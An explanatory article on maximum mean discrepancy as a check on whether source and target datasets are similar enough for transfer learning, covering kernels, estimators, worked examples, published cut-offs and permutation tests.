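# Maximum mean discrepancy as a test of whether two datasets are similar enough for transfer learning

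## What maximum mean discrepancy measures and how it is estimated

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, measures the distance between two probability distributions. One can estimate it from a sample of each distribution without fitting a model to either. Researchers in machine learning and bioinformatics introduced it in 2006 as the basis of a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. People now also compute it before reusing a trained model on new data, and take a small value as a sign that the new data are similar enough to the old for the model to work.

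Suppose a hospital has obtained a chest X-ray classifier from another hospital. It has a few hundred X-rays of its own but no diagnoses for them, so it cannot count the classifier's mistakes before deciding whether to use it. The X-rays used to train the classifier are the source data, and the X-rays the hospital wants to classify are the target data. Transfer learning is the reuse of a model or data from one setting for a task in another, with or without further training. It can give a worse result on the target than the target data alone would have given, which is called negative transfer.

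Under *input shift*, the X-rays change, perhaps because the second hospital has an older scanner, but a given image would still get the same diagnosis. Under *concept shift*, the diagnosis for a given image changes, perhaps because the second hospital's radiologists use a stricter definition of pneumonia. The two shifts often occur together. Without labels for the target data, MMD can only compare inputs, so its true value is exactly zero under a pure concept shift.

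People disagree about how to decide whether the maximum mean discrepancy between two datasets is small enough for transfer learning. Some compare it with a fixed cut-off. Others run a significance test, or an equivalence test, which assumes that the datasets differ and requires evidence that the difference is small. Others hold that nothing replaces measuring the model's performance directly. All of them need to know what the discrepancy measures the distance between.

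### Kernels and averages

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns a score for how alike they are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ, the bandwidth, sets the scale of distance. Two identical points score 1. Points one bandwidth apart score 0.61, points two bandwidths apart 0.14, and points three apart 0.01, so that beyond a few bandwidths all points count as equally unlike. With images or text the data points are usually a representation, that is, the numerical features that a neural network computes internally, because distances between raw pixels mean little.

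A scoring function k is a kernel only if there is some list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). The method is attractive because nobody has to write the list out, but the list must exist for the lengths and distances below to make sense.

Now take a distribution P and a fixed point t, and average the score between t and a random draw from P. Doing this for every t gives a function, high where P puts much of its probability and low where it puts little, rather like a smoothed histogram. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, review the theory of this function, which goes by the name of the kernel mean embedding and the symbol μ_P. Each distribution becomes one function, and MMD is the distance between two such functions:

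$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|.$$

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, define it in just this way. The name, however, comes from an equivalent definition, which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, take as their starting point. Look for a function f that is large on points from P and small on points from Q, and record the gap between its average under P and its average under Q. MMD is the largest gap that any function in a certain set can achieve:

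$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \sup_{\|f\|\le 1}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(Y)]\big),\qquad X\sim P,\; Y\sim Q.$$

The set consists of the functions that one can build by adding up weighted copies of the kernel, centred at various points, with a norm of at most 1. This is the unit ball of the kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*. With a Gaussian kernel, the norm increases as a function gets taller or more jagged, so the limit restricts both. Without a limit on height, one could multiply the gap by a thousand by multiplying f by a thousand. The statistic would also be useless on finite samples if jaggedness were unrestricted. If two samples have no point in common, some continuous function equals 1 at every point of one and −1 at every point of the other, so the gap would be 2 whatever the distributions were. Gretton and colleagues therefore want a set that is rich enough to separate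 any two distributions but restrictive enough for an estimate to converge as the samples grow.

The two definitions agree because the average of f under P equals the inner product of f with μ_P, so the gap between the two averages is the inner product of f with μ_P − μ_Q. Among functions of length 1, the one that makes this gap largest points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and the gap it achieves is the length of that difference. Plotting this function, known as the witness function, shows where the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues computed it from 20,000 draws for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

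### What a kernel can miss

The choice of kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. In the extreme case, a kernel that gives every pair of points the same score makes MMD zero for any two distributions. The linear kernel, which people do use, scores two points by their inner product. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) shows that the squared MMD with this kernel is the squared distance between the two means. Suppose one distribution puts half its probability on −1 and half on 1, and another puts half on −3 and half on 3. Both have mean 0, so the linear kernel gives an MMD of zero, while a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.93, nearly half the largest possible value of 2. A polynomial kernel of degree two detects differences in means and covariances but cannot separate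 two distributions that differ only in the heaviness of their tails.

A kernel is *characteristic* if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic, as are the Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels, which Liu and Gandy (2026) also list in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Sriperumbudur and colleagues explain why for kernels that depend only on the difference between two points. A distribution can be broken down into frequencies, much like a sound, and this breakdown determines the distribution completely. Squared MMD is the squared difference between the two distributions' breakdowns, added up over all frequencies, with a weight on each frequency that depends on the kernel. If the weight does not vanish over any stretch of frequencies, MMD is positive whenever the distributions differ. The sinc kernel, sin(σd)/d for points a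 distance d apart, gives zero weight to everything above a certain frequency, so it is not characteristic.

The Gaussian kernel gives some weight to every frequency, but the weight falls off very fast as frequency increases. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that for any positive value, however small, there are distributions with a real difference between them whose MMD is smaller still. They construct such pairs by making the difference oscillate rapidly. For example, multiplying a standard normal density by 1 + sin(x) gives another valid density, and the squared MMD between the two at bandwidth 1 is 0.10. Multiplying by 1 + sin(5x) instead gives a squared MMD of 0.00007. In both cases about 30 per cent of the probability would have to move to turn one density into the other. With a characteristic kernel, an MMD of exactly zero means the distributions are identical, but a small MMD does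 not establish that they are similar, and a finite sample never gives the exact value.

### From distributions to samples

To compute MMD one squares it, because the square breaks up into averages of kernel scores:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)].$$

Here X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. The first term is the average similarity between two source points, and the second is the average similarity between two target points. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a source point and a target point. If the distributions coincide, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. If they differ, points are on average more alike within a distribution than across the two, so the total is positive.

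There are two standard ways to put samples into this formula. Write x₁, …, x_m for the source points and y₁, …, y_n for the target points. The biased estimate replaces each average by an average over all the pairs available:

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{m}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The estimate is too high on average because its first two sums pair each point with itself. Of the m² ordered pairs of source points, m are self-pairs, and a Gaussian kernel gives each of these its maximum value, 1. The same happens with the target points. The formula for the distributions requires independent draws, and a point is not independent of itself. The self-pairs therefore bias both within-sample averages upward, while the cross term has no such pairs. Liu and Gandy describe the estimate as biased but consistent, which means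 that the excess disappears as the samples grow.

The unbiased estimate drops the self-comparisons and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative, even though the quantity it estimates cannot. When the two distributions are the same, the estimates average zero, so some negative values are expected even if the code is correct.

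Both estimates need a number of kernel scores that grows with the square of the total number of points, so 10,000 points in each dataset require about 400 million scores. Gretton and colleagues also give a faster version, for use when data are plentiful, whose running time grows in proportion to the number of points.

### Four points by hand

Let the source sample be {0, 1}, the target sample be {1, 2}, and the kernel be exp(−d²/2), a Gaussian with bandwidth 1, where d is the distance between two points. The distances between these points are 0, 1 and 2, for which the kernel equals 1, 0.607 and 0.135.

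The source sample has four ordered pairs. Two are self-comparisons, which score 1, and the other two score 0.607, so the average is 0.803 with the self-comparisons and 0.607 without them. The target sample has the same spacing, so its averages are the same. There are also four pairs between the samples: 0 with 1, 0 with 2, 1 with 1, and 1 with 2. They score 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, an average of 0.587. Both estimates include the pair of 1 with 1 because it consists of two separate observations that happen to be equal.

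| | Biased estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average score within the source sample | 0.803 | 0.607 |
| Average score within the target sample | 0.803 | 0.607 |
| Average score between the samples | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Squared MMD | 0.43 | 0.04 |

For the same four points and the same kernel, the biased estimate of squared MMD is 0.43 and the unbiased estimate is 0.04. The difference comes entirely from comparing points with themselves, which the biased estimate includes. These self-comparisons are a large share of the pairs when samples are small. Papers also use "MMD" for both the squared value and its square root, which is 0.66 for the biased estimate here. To interpret a reported MMD of 0.04, a reader needs to know which estimate it is and whether the square root has been taken.

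The witness function connects these figures with the first definition. Before scaling, its value at t is the average score of t against the source sample minus its average score against the target sample. The point 1 is in both samples, so its terms cancel, and the function equals 0.43 at 0, zero at 1 and −0.43 at 2. Its average is 0.216 over the source sample and −0.216 over the target sample. The gap between these averages, 0.43, is the squared MMD. Dividing the function by its length, 0.66, brings it within the limit of 1 and changes the gap to 0.66, which is the MMD.

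If the target sample were also {0, 1}, like the source, the biased estimate would be exactly 0 and the unbiased estimate −0.39. Gretton and colleagues also offer a third, slightly simpler formula for samples of the same size. It pairs each source point with a target point and leaves out the score between the two members of a pair. This estimate is also unbiased, but it depends on an arbitrary pairing. In the original example, pairing source points 0 and 1 with target points 1 and 2, respectively, gives 0.08, and swapping the target points gives 0. With thousands of points, the choice of pairing hardly matters.

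The bandwidth of 1 matches the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the two samples taken together. For these four points, that median is 1. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) used this rule as a compromise. With a bandwidth near zero, no two distinct points count as similar, and with a very large one, all points do. In both cases the differences between the samples disappear. The paper called the rule only a heuristic and the best choice of bandwidth an open problem.

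Earlier work had established that the error of the usual estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√m + 1/√n, and Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on that rate. Since the two terms add, the error depends mostly on the smaller sample, which in transfer learning is nearly always the target. A bound that Gretton and colleagues proved in 2006 gives a rough idea of the size of the error. With a Gaussian kernel, the biased estimate of MMD (not its square) can never exceed about 1.41. With 100 points in each sample, the bound puts this estimate within 0.78 of the true value with 95 per cent probability. Enlarging the source sample to a million points reduces the margin to 0.47, and further source data do almost nothing. Increasing the target sample from 100 points to 400 then halves the margin to 0.24. The actual error is usually much smaller, because the bound has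 to hold for every pair of distributions, but the hospital with a few hundred X-rays would still gain little from more of the other hospital's images.

### The question in 2006

Maximum mean discrepancy was developed for a problem in combining data. In July 2006, Borgwardt, Gretton and colleagues observed in *Integrating structured biological data by Kernel Maximum Mean Discrepancy* that many data integration problems in bioinformatics require deciding whether two sets of observations have the same distribution. In a typical case, two laboratories study the same type of tissue using microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Researchers then need to know whether to analyse the results jointly or whether differences in procedure have introduced systematic differences between them.

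Gretton and colleagues tested this in their second 2006 paper on pairs of datasets, such as microarrays from normal and from tumour tissue. They repeatedly drew two samples, sometimes both from one dataset and sometimes one from each, so they knew whether the samples came from the same source. The tissue data were a hard case, with samples of 25 and 12,600 measurements per observation. When the samples came from different tissues, an MMD test that used the unbiased estimate and a threshold from resampling the data wrongly accepted them as the same in 1 per cent of repetitions. A multivariate t-test, which compares means, accepted them every time. So did another MMD test in the paper, which used the same kernel and data but took the biased estimate and a threshold from a general bound like the one above. With samples this small, the bound was too conservative to detect the difference.

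Pooling two datasets also requires them to be more similar than reusing a classifier does. People who merge datasets have reason to worry about any systematic difference, because they may later mistake a difference between the sources for a real pattern. People who reuse a classifier can accept many differences, provided these don't affect its answers. Gretton and colleagues encountered a similar issue in the same paper, when they used MMD to match columns between databases, such as Wage and Salary. They noted that corresponding columns in real databases may well have different distributions, so matching cannot rely on comparing distributions alone.

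## The case for a fixed cut-off

A fixed cut-off is the simplest way for the hospital to decide. The hospital computes the MMD between the other hospital's X-rays and its own, and uses the classifier only if the result is below a value chosen in advance. It needs the other hospital's X-rays, or at least their representations, but it needs no diagnoses for its own images and does not have to train anything.

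People usually turn to transfer learning because they lack labels, so a rule that doesn't need them has a considerable advantage. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), a survey of ways to predict whether transfer will work, lists MMD among the measures that can be computed before training. Computing it for a few thousand images takes a few minutes, while a radiologist would need weeks to label them. Fixing the cut-off in advance also makes it harder for a hospital that has already paid for the classifier to decide afterwards that almost any value is small enough.

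With a Gaussian kernel, squared MMD also lies on a bounded scale, from 0 to 2. It cannot be negative because it is a squared distance. The kernel's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the two within-sample averages add up to at most 2, and squared MMD cannot exceed their sum. A value near 2 requires two datasets that are far apart, each tightly bunched compared with the bandwidth.

One can work out what a cut-off on this scale means in a simple case. Take two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means are δ apart, and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1. Then

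$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{3}}\left(1-e^{-\delta^2/6}\right).$$

The squared MMD reaches 0.1 when the means are about 0.7 standard deviations apart and 0.5 when they are about 1.8 apart. It never exceeds 1.15, however far apart the means are. An engineer who knew from experience that a model tolerates a shift of 0.7 standard deviations could reasonably set a cut-off of 0.1 for that model and kernel on that kind of data. The case for a fixed cut-off is strongest when, as here, someone has tied the number to a known consequence. The same number may not mean the same thing in another study.

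### Where the published numbers came from

The most explicit cut-offs come from peen forming, a field with no transfer results, in which manufacturers shape large metal panels such as wing skins by firing small shot at them. *Vision-Based Artificial Intelligence for Adaptive Peen Forming* (Farooq, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviews computer vision systems from related processes that manufacturers might reuse for peen forming. It proposes that direct transfer is likely to be effective when the MMD is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.5, it recommends fine-tuning, which is further training on a small amount of labelled target data. Above 0.5, it recommends either training from scratch or domain adaptation, which adjusts a model so that it represents source and target data similarly.

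Farooq and colleagues call the scheme extrapolated and say that it needs validation. They predict MMD values of 0.3 to 0.5 for sheet forming, 0.5 to 0.7 for additive manufacturing and 0.6 to 0.8 for welding, but they had no peen-forming benchmark to measure them on. If the predictions are right, none of these processes qualifies for direct transfer. They also propose testing transfer by applying a source model to 50 to 100 peen-forming images, recording the drop in accuracy, and then fine-tuning on 20, 50 and 100 samples, but nobody had done this. Running the test for several source processes, and computing MMD for each, would show whether 0.1 and 0.5 are the right cut-offs.

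A more immediate problem is that the formula in the review defines squared MMD, but the bands refer to "MMD". A team that obtained a squared MMD of 0.3 would fine-tune if the bands apply to the square, but would adapt the model or start again if they apply to the root, which is 0.55. The formula also uses the squared distance between the average activations of a network such as ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, instead of a Gaussian kernel. This distance has no upper limit, so the bands cannot be interpreted on the scale of 0 to 2. Like any linear kernel, it compares only the means of the activations.

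A much smaller number comes from software for monitoring models in use. Evidently AI's open-source library compares a model's recent inputs with a reference set and reports "drift" when the two differ too much. Its documentation page *Embeddings drift parameters*, which covers versions up to 0.6.7, gives a default MMD threshold of 0.015 for embeddings (representations of texts or images). The page does not explain how the company arrived at 0.015, or say whether the threshold applies to MMD or its square.

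By default, the library uses the 0.015 threshold only on datasets of more than 1,000 objects. For smaller ones, it splits the reference data at random into two parts, computes the MMD between them, and repeats this 100 times. It reports drift if the MMD between reference and recent data exceeds the 95th percentile of those values. If the library uses the biased estimate of squared MMD, which includes comparisons of each point with itself, a fixed threshold could report drift in small samples where there is none. For example, if two different points score 0.6 on average, two samples of 50 points from the same distribution give an average estimate of 0.016, which is already above the threshold. For samples of 1,000, the average is 0.0008. The random splits correct for this imperfectly. Each part is smaller than the whole reference set, so the values between parts are somewhat high, which makes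 a real change a little harder to detect.

The default threshold of 0.015 may no longer apply. In April 2025, Evidently AI released version 0.7, whose new interface is incompatible with the old one. *Embeddings drift*, the corresponding page for the new interface, gives no MMD threshold and describes the feature as coming soon. A later release added an embedding drift metric, but 0.015 is a documented default only for the old versions.

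Evidently AI also did not recommend MMD as the first choice. Its library's default method was a classifier trained to tell reference data from recent data. The company's blog describes the experiments behind this preference, in which staff embedded three collections of text with two different models and gradually raised the share of one category in the recent data. In one collection, food reviews, they added more neutral reviews to mostly positive ones, and MMD responded only weakly. It was also slower to compute than the alternatives. The company presents the work as a source of rules of thumb, not as academic research, and advises users to tune thresholds to their own data. It also warns that no definition of data change strictly tracks model quality, since some models perform well on shifted data.

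This is sensible advice for an alarm. If the value goes above 0.015, someone looks at the data, and a false alarm wastes an hour or two. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a classifier would instead rely on a value below the threshold, and nobody would look any further. Evidently AI set its default for alarms and offers no evidence that it works for adoption decisions.

Zhou, Li and Han (2023), in *An Intelligent Multi-Local Model Bearing Fault Diagnosis Method Using Small Sample Fusion*, use two MMD cut-offs to decide how much of a source model to keep when diagnosing motor bearing faults from vibration and electrical current. At 0.15 or below, they keep all the layers that extract features and retrain the rest. Between 0.15 and 0.65, they keep only the early layers and add a new one that weights the features. At 0.65 or above, they clean the source data and measure again, and if the value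 is still too high, they consider the method inapplicable. Their formula takes the square root, so the cut-offs correspond to about 0.02 and 0.42 for squared MMD.

They set the cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.65 "based on relevant experience" and then tried them on three target datasets from one test rig. The first differed from the source slightly in motor speed, the second also in load, and the third also in the size of the damage to the bearing. The MMD values were 0.110, 0.382 and 0.857, so one dataset fell into each band. In each case the procedure designed for that band gave the best accuracy of the three: 83.33, 86.67 and 77.34 per cent. This is evidence that the appropriate amount of reuse depends on the distance, but it gives very little support for 0.15 and 0.65 in particular, because any first cut-off between 0.110 and 0.382, combined with any second one between 0.382 and 0.857, would have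 sorted the three datasets in the same way.

The cleaning step also weakens the upper cut-off. Zhou and colleagues leave out one source point at a time, recompute MMD, and discard the points whose removal lowers it by more than the average. Since they select points by their effect on MMD, cleaning will tend to lower it whether or not the remaining data suit the task any better. A dataset that falls below 0.65 only after cleaning has therefore not met the same standard as one that started below it.

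Some researchers compute MMD as a safeguard without saying what value would have stopped them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *High Precision Detection Pipe Bursts Based on Small Sample Diagnostic Method*, measured it before training to prevent negative transfer. They obtained 1.56 between two simulated water networks and 1.68 between simulated data and a real network in Hainan, and went ahead in both cases. With 30 target samples in the simulated case, their method reached an accuracy of 95.56 per cent, against 70 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18 network. Because the method included an adaptation step, Farooq and colleagues' bands would also have supported going ahead, but Zhou and colleagues' rule would have required the team to clean the source data or give up. Shi and colleagues mention both Gaussian and linear kernels without saying which they used, so it is unclear whether their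 scale has a maximum or how close 1.56 is to it.

### Cut-offs fitted to transfer results

Paul, Vogt and colleagues (2018) derived their cut-offs from measured transfer in *A Comparison of Two Strategies for Avoiding Negative Transfer in Domain Adaptation*. They used aerial images of two German towns, Vaihingen and Potsdam, and the task was to label each pixel as building, tree, low vegetation or paved surface. Within each town they paired the image patches, took one as source and the other as target, and adapted the source classifier to the target without using target labels. They did this by gradually replacing source pixels in the training set with target pixels that carried guessed labels. They counted a case as negative transfer if, when checked against the true labels, the adapted classifier did worse on the target than the same classifier without adaptation. The usual comparison is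 with a model trained on the target data alone.

Adaptation did harm in most cases, so Paul and colleagues asked whether MMD could identify those cases beforehand. They used the biased estimate of squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel, drew 10,000 pixels from each patch, and averaged over ten draws. For each town, they looked for the cut-off that best separated harmful from harmless adaptations. When the MMD exceeded the cut-off, they kept the unadapted classifier.

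| | Vaihingen | Potsdam |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut-off for squared MMD | 0.073 | 0.037 |
| Harmful adaptations that the cut-off ruled out | about 60% | about 70% |
| Harmless adaptations that it also ruled out | about 45% | about 30% |
| Cases without negative transfer, adapting always | 37% | 28% |
| Cases without negative transfer, using the cut-off | about 75% | about 75% |
| Average change in accuracy, adapting always | −1.5 points | −2.8 points |
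| Average change in accuracy, using the cut-off | −0.1 points | −0.1 points |

Most of the rise to 75 per cent under the fixed cut-off comes from not adapting, since a case in which the old classifier was kept counts as free of negative transfer. One can work out from the rates in the table what happened in the cases that passed. In Vaihingen, 63 per cent of all adaptations were harmful. The cut-off let through about 40 per cent of these, or 25 per cent of all cases, and a little over half of the harmless ones, or 20 per cent of all cases. So more than half of the adaptations below the cut-off still did harm. In Potsdam the figure is also about half. Never adapting would have given an average change of exactly zero, slightly better than the −0.1 points that the cut-off achieved in both towns.

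These are also the most favourable conditions a cut-off could have, because Paul and colleagues chose each value using the target labels and judged it on the same pairs of images. They say they wanted to show its potential under optimal conditions. Without target labels, no one could have found 0.073 or 0.037. The Vaihingen value is nearly twice the Potsdam value, even though the features, kernel formula and sample size were the same, so using it on Potsdam would have allowed adaptations at distances well above the best cut-off there. Paul and colleagues found only a weak correlation between MMD and the effect of adaptation. They think MMD was not a better predictor because of concept shift, since the relation between pixels and labels differed from patch to patch.

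### Average distances and rankings

Even if nobody can say what value of MMD is small, it can still be used to find which of several sources is closest to the target. Yang, Gou and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to forecasting the output of gas wells in *Domain adaption and physical constrains transfer learning for shale gas production*. The source data came from 268 wells in an established field in south-west China, and the target data from 52 wells in a newer one. They divided the source history into six periods, choosing the boundaries so that the periods differed from one another as much as possible, and computed the MMD between each period and the target. They then averaged all but the largest of these distances, and shared the model's weights only between the target and the periods no farther away than that average.

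The cut-off now comes from the data, so it adjusts to the kernel and to the scale of the measurements. Suppose the six distances are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The average of the five smallest is 0.03, so the first three periods pass. If every distance were twenty times as large, the average would be 0.6 and the same three periods would pass. The nearest period always passes, however far away it is, and the farthest always fails, however close it is, unless all the distances are equal. The rule therefore cannot lead to the conclusion that none of the source data are suitable, or that all of them are.

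Yang and colleagues report that their method raised R², the share of variation that the forecasts explain, by 9.2 per cent on average over ordinary fine-tuning. But besides applying the average-distance rule, the method split the source data into periods and trained the model to reduce the MMD between source and target features. Without a version that used all six periods, one cannot tell how much of the gain, if any, came from the rule.

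A simpler procedure is to rank the candidate sources by MMD and take the nearest few. *Air pollutant prediction model based on transfer learning two-stage attention mechanism* similarly uses MMD to choose monitoring stations whose records can help a station with only six months of data. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Rolling Bearing Fault Diagnosis Based on Multi-Source Domain Joint Structure Preservation Transfer*, rank candidates and keep the nearest three. In one of their experiments, the targets were recordings from their own test rig, and the candidates were eight datasets from other laboratories' equipment. The MMD values ranged from about 10⁻³⁵ to 0.0555, so a cut-off of 0.1 would have admitted all eight, while ranking still narrowed the choice.

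Ranking candidate sources by MMD avoids the need to interpret a value in absolute terms, provided that the kernel, bandwidth and representation are the same for every candidate. The number of points should also be the same if one uses the biased estimate, or a small source could rank lower merely because of its size.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the differences between candidates matter. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used six operating conditions of the same rig, each in turn as the target. For the first condition, four of the five candidates had MMD values between 2.55 × 10⁻¹³ and 2.58 × 10⁻¹³. Contrary to their own ranking, they kept the one at 2.58 and dropped one at 2.55, a choice that is unlikely to have made any difference. Their diagnoses were on average 98.63 per cent accurate in this experiment and 98.93 per cent in the one with other laboratories' equipment.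 They did not test the rejected sources, which might have done as well.

Ranking also requires several labelled sources, which Paul and colleagues note may be unrealistic in practice. A hospital with only one classifier available has nothing to rank. With five, it could find the closest one in an afternoon. But if all five came from children's hospitals and its own patients were adults, the ranking would still put one of them first, even if none was similar enough for transfer.

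## The case for a significance test

Neither a ranking nor a cut-off accounts for chance. If the hospital split its own X-rays at random into two piles and computed the maximum mean discrepancy between them, it would almost never get exactly zero. Supporters of a significance test hold that a value can be interpreted only by comparing it with its null distribution, the spread of estimates obtained when both samples come from the same distribution. A squared MMD of 0.05 is large if chance alone rarely gives more than 0.01, but unremarkable if chance often gives 0.1. Squared MMD values are also not comparable across kernels, so *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares kernels by how often a test based on each one detects a known difference.

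In transfer learning, such a test can be used to decide whether to apply a transfer method. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Realistic Transfer Learning Methods*, Liu (2020) develops tests of whether source and target features come from different distributions, and recommends transfer learning methods when they do. In *Transfer Learning Framework for Battery Lifetime Prediction Using Early Cycle Data*, Schürmann (2023) studies when transfer is worthwhile using Kolmogorov-Smirnov-type tests, which compare one feature at a time. Our hospital would use the classifier unchanged unless the test found a difference.

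### Reshuffling the data

A permutation test obtains the null distribution from the data themselves. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the procedure for m source points and n target points:

1. Compute the squared MMD between the two samples.
2. Pool all m + n points and put them in random order. Call the first m "source" and the rest "target", wherever they came from, and compute the squared MMD again.
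3. Repeat step 2 many times. The results approximate the null distribution.
4. Choose a significance level, usually 5 per cent, and take the matching percentile of the reshuffled values, here the 95th, as the threshold.
5. Reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same if the value from step 1 exceeds the threshold.

One can also express the result as a p-value, the proportion of values at least as large as the original. If the original value is T and B reshuffles give T₁, …, T_B, then

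$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B}.$$

The added 1 counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible orderings. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

The four points from the first section show how this changes how we interpret an estimate. The source sample was {0, 1} and the target sample {1, 2}, and the biased estimate of squared MMD was 0.43, which looks substantial on a scale from 0 to 2. There are six ways to divide the pooled points 0, 1, 1 and 2 into a source pair and a target pair. Four of them put 0 with a 1 and the other 1 with 2, and give 0.43 again. The other two put the 1s together and give 0.35. The observed value is the largest that any division gives, but four of the six give it, so the p-value is 0.67. With so few points, no result could have been significant.

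If both samples come from one distribution, the labels "source" and "target" are arbitrary, and every ordering of the pooled points is equally probable. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) bases its test on this property, known as exchangeability. The MMD computed with the original labels is then one of many equally probable values, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top 5 per cent. Unlike thresholds from large-sample approximations, this guarantee holds for samples of any size. It also holds when the test uses random reshuffles instead of every ordering, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes.

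### A threshold that adapts

Every reshuffle uses the same kernel, bandwidth, features and sample sizes as the original comparison, so the threshold adjusts to all of them. The test also removes some of the ambiguities of fixed cut-offs. Taking the square root of the biased estimate does not change the order of the values, so it does not change the p-value. With a Gaussian kernel and samples of equal size, the biased and unbiased estimates also rank the reshuffles in the same order and give the same p-value, even though the estimates can be as far apart as 0.43 and 0.04.

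A result that Gretton and colleagues proved in 2012 describes how the threshold behaves in large samples. For two samples of m points from the same distribution, the unbiased estimate, multiplied by m, behaves like

$$2\sum_{l}\lambda_l\,(w_l^2-1),$$

where the w's are independent standard normal variables and the λ's are positive weights that depend on the kernel and on the distribution of the data. The threshold is therefore roughly a constant divided by m, and changing the bandwidth or the network that supplies the features changes the constant. For standard normal data in one dimension and a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, the constant works out at about 1.5 for a 5 per cent test. The threshold is then 0.015 with 100 points in each sample and 0.0015 with 1,000. A fixed cut-off of 0.015 would match the test at the first size and be ten times too high at the second. With real features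 nobody has to calculate the weights, because the reshuffling takes care of them.

The guarantee depends on the points being independent. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), one dataset contained four mammograms per examination, and the researchers reshuffled whole examinations instead of single images. Four images of one patient resemble one another, so shuffling them separately would make the null distribution too narrow and cause too many false alarms. The hospital should likewise keep all of a patient's X-rays together when it shuffles. On test sets drawn without any shift, the MMD tests by Roschewitz and colleagues gave false alarms at about the expected rate of 5 per cent.

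The significance level limits only these false alarms. They matter most to someone who monitors a classifier and does not want to investigate every random fluctuation. For a hospital deciding whether to adopt a classifier, the worse mistake is to go ahead when the data do differ. The probability that a test detects a real difference is called its power, and the significance level does not guarantee that it is high.

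### What the software reports

Open-source libraries make the test easy to run. One of them, Alibi Detect from the company Seldon, returns a p-value and, on request, the squared MMD and the threshold computed from the reshuffles. Seldon's documentation page *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* defines MMD as the squared distance, so both numbers are on the same scale. The threshold shows how large the discrepancy would have had to be for the software to report a shift, which a p-value alone does not show.

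DataEval, a library for checking datasets, also returns the p-value, the squared MMD and the threshold. Its defaults are a significance level of 0.05, a bandwidth from the median heuristic and 100 reshuffles. With 100 reshuffles, the p-value is rough. One that would be 0.05 with unlimited reshuffling will typically come out between 0.01 and 0.09. A hospital whose result lies near the threshold should use one or two thousand reshuffles, as researchers commonly do.

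Reshuffling takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for alternatives. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the statistic so that its null distribution is approximately standard normal, whatever the data. The test runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. The speedup is hardly worth that loss for a decision that a hospital makes once, with a few hundred target images.

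### "Failing Loudly" and later studies

The best-known comparison of such tests on images is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They altered test images from two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small pictures of objects in CIFAR-10, by adding noise, rotating and shifting the images, removing examples of one class, or applying perturbations designed to fool a classifier. For most alterations they varied both the strength and the share of images affected, from 10 to 100 per cent. They then tested at the 5 per cent level whether the altered images came from the same distribution as unaltered ones, using between 10 and 10,000 test images. They used no more than 1,000 for the MMD tests because they require so much computation.

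They also varied the representation. MMD did best on 32 features from an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses the image. Averaged over all the shifts, it detected 20 per cent of them with 10 test images, 43 per cent with 100 and 61 per cent with 1,000. On the raw pixels, the figures were 14, 28 and 55 per cent. The averages conceal large differences between shifts, of which these are some, all for MMD on the autoencoder features:

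| Change to the test images | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| Some examples of one class removed | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| Slight rotation, displacement and zoom | 17% | 30% | 63% |
| Strong rotation, displacement and zoom | 30% | 47% | 87% |
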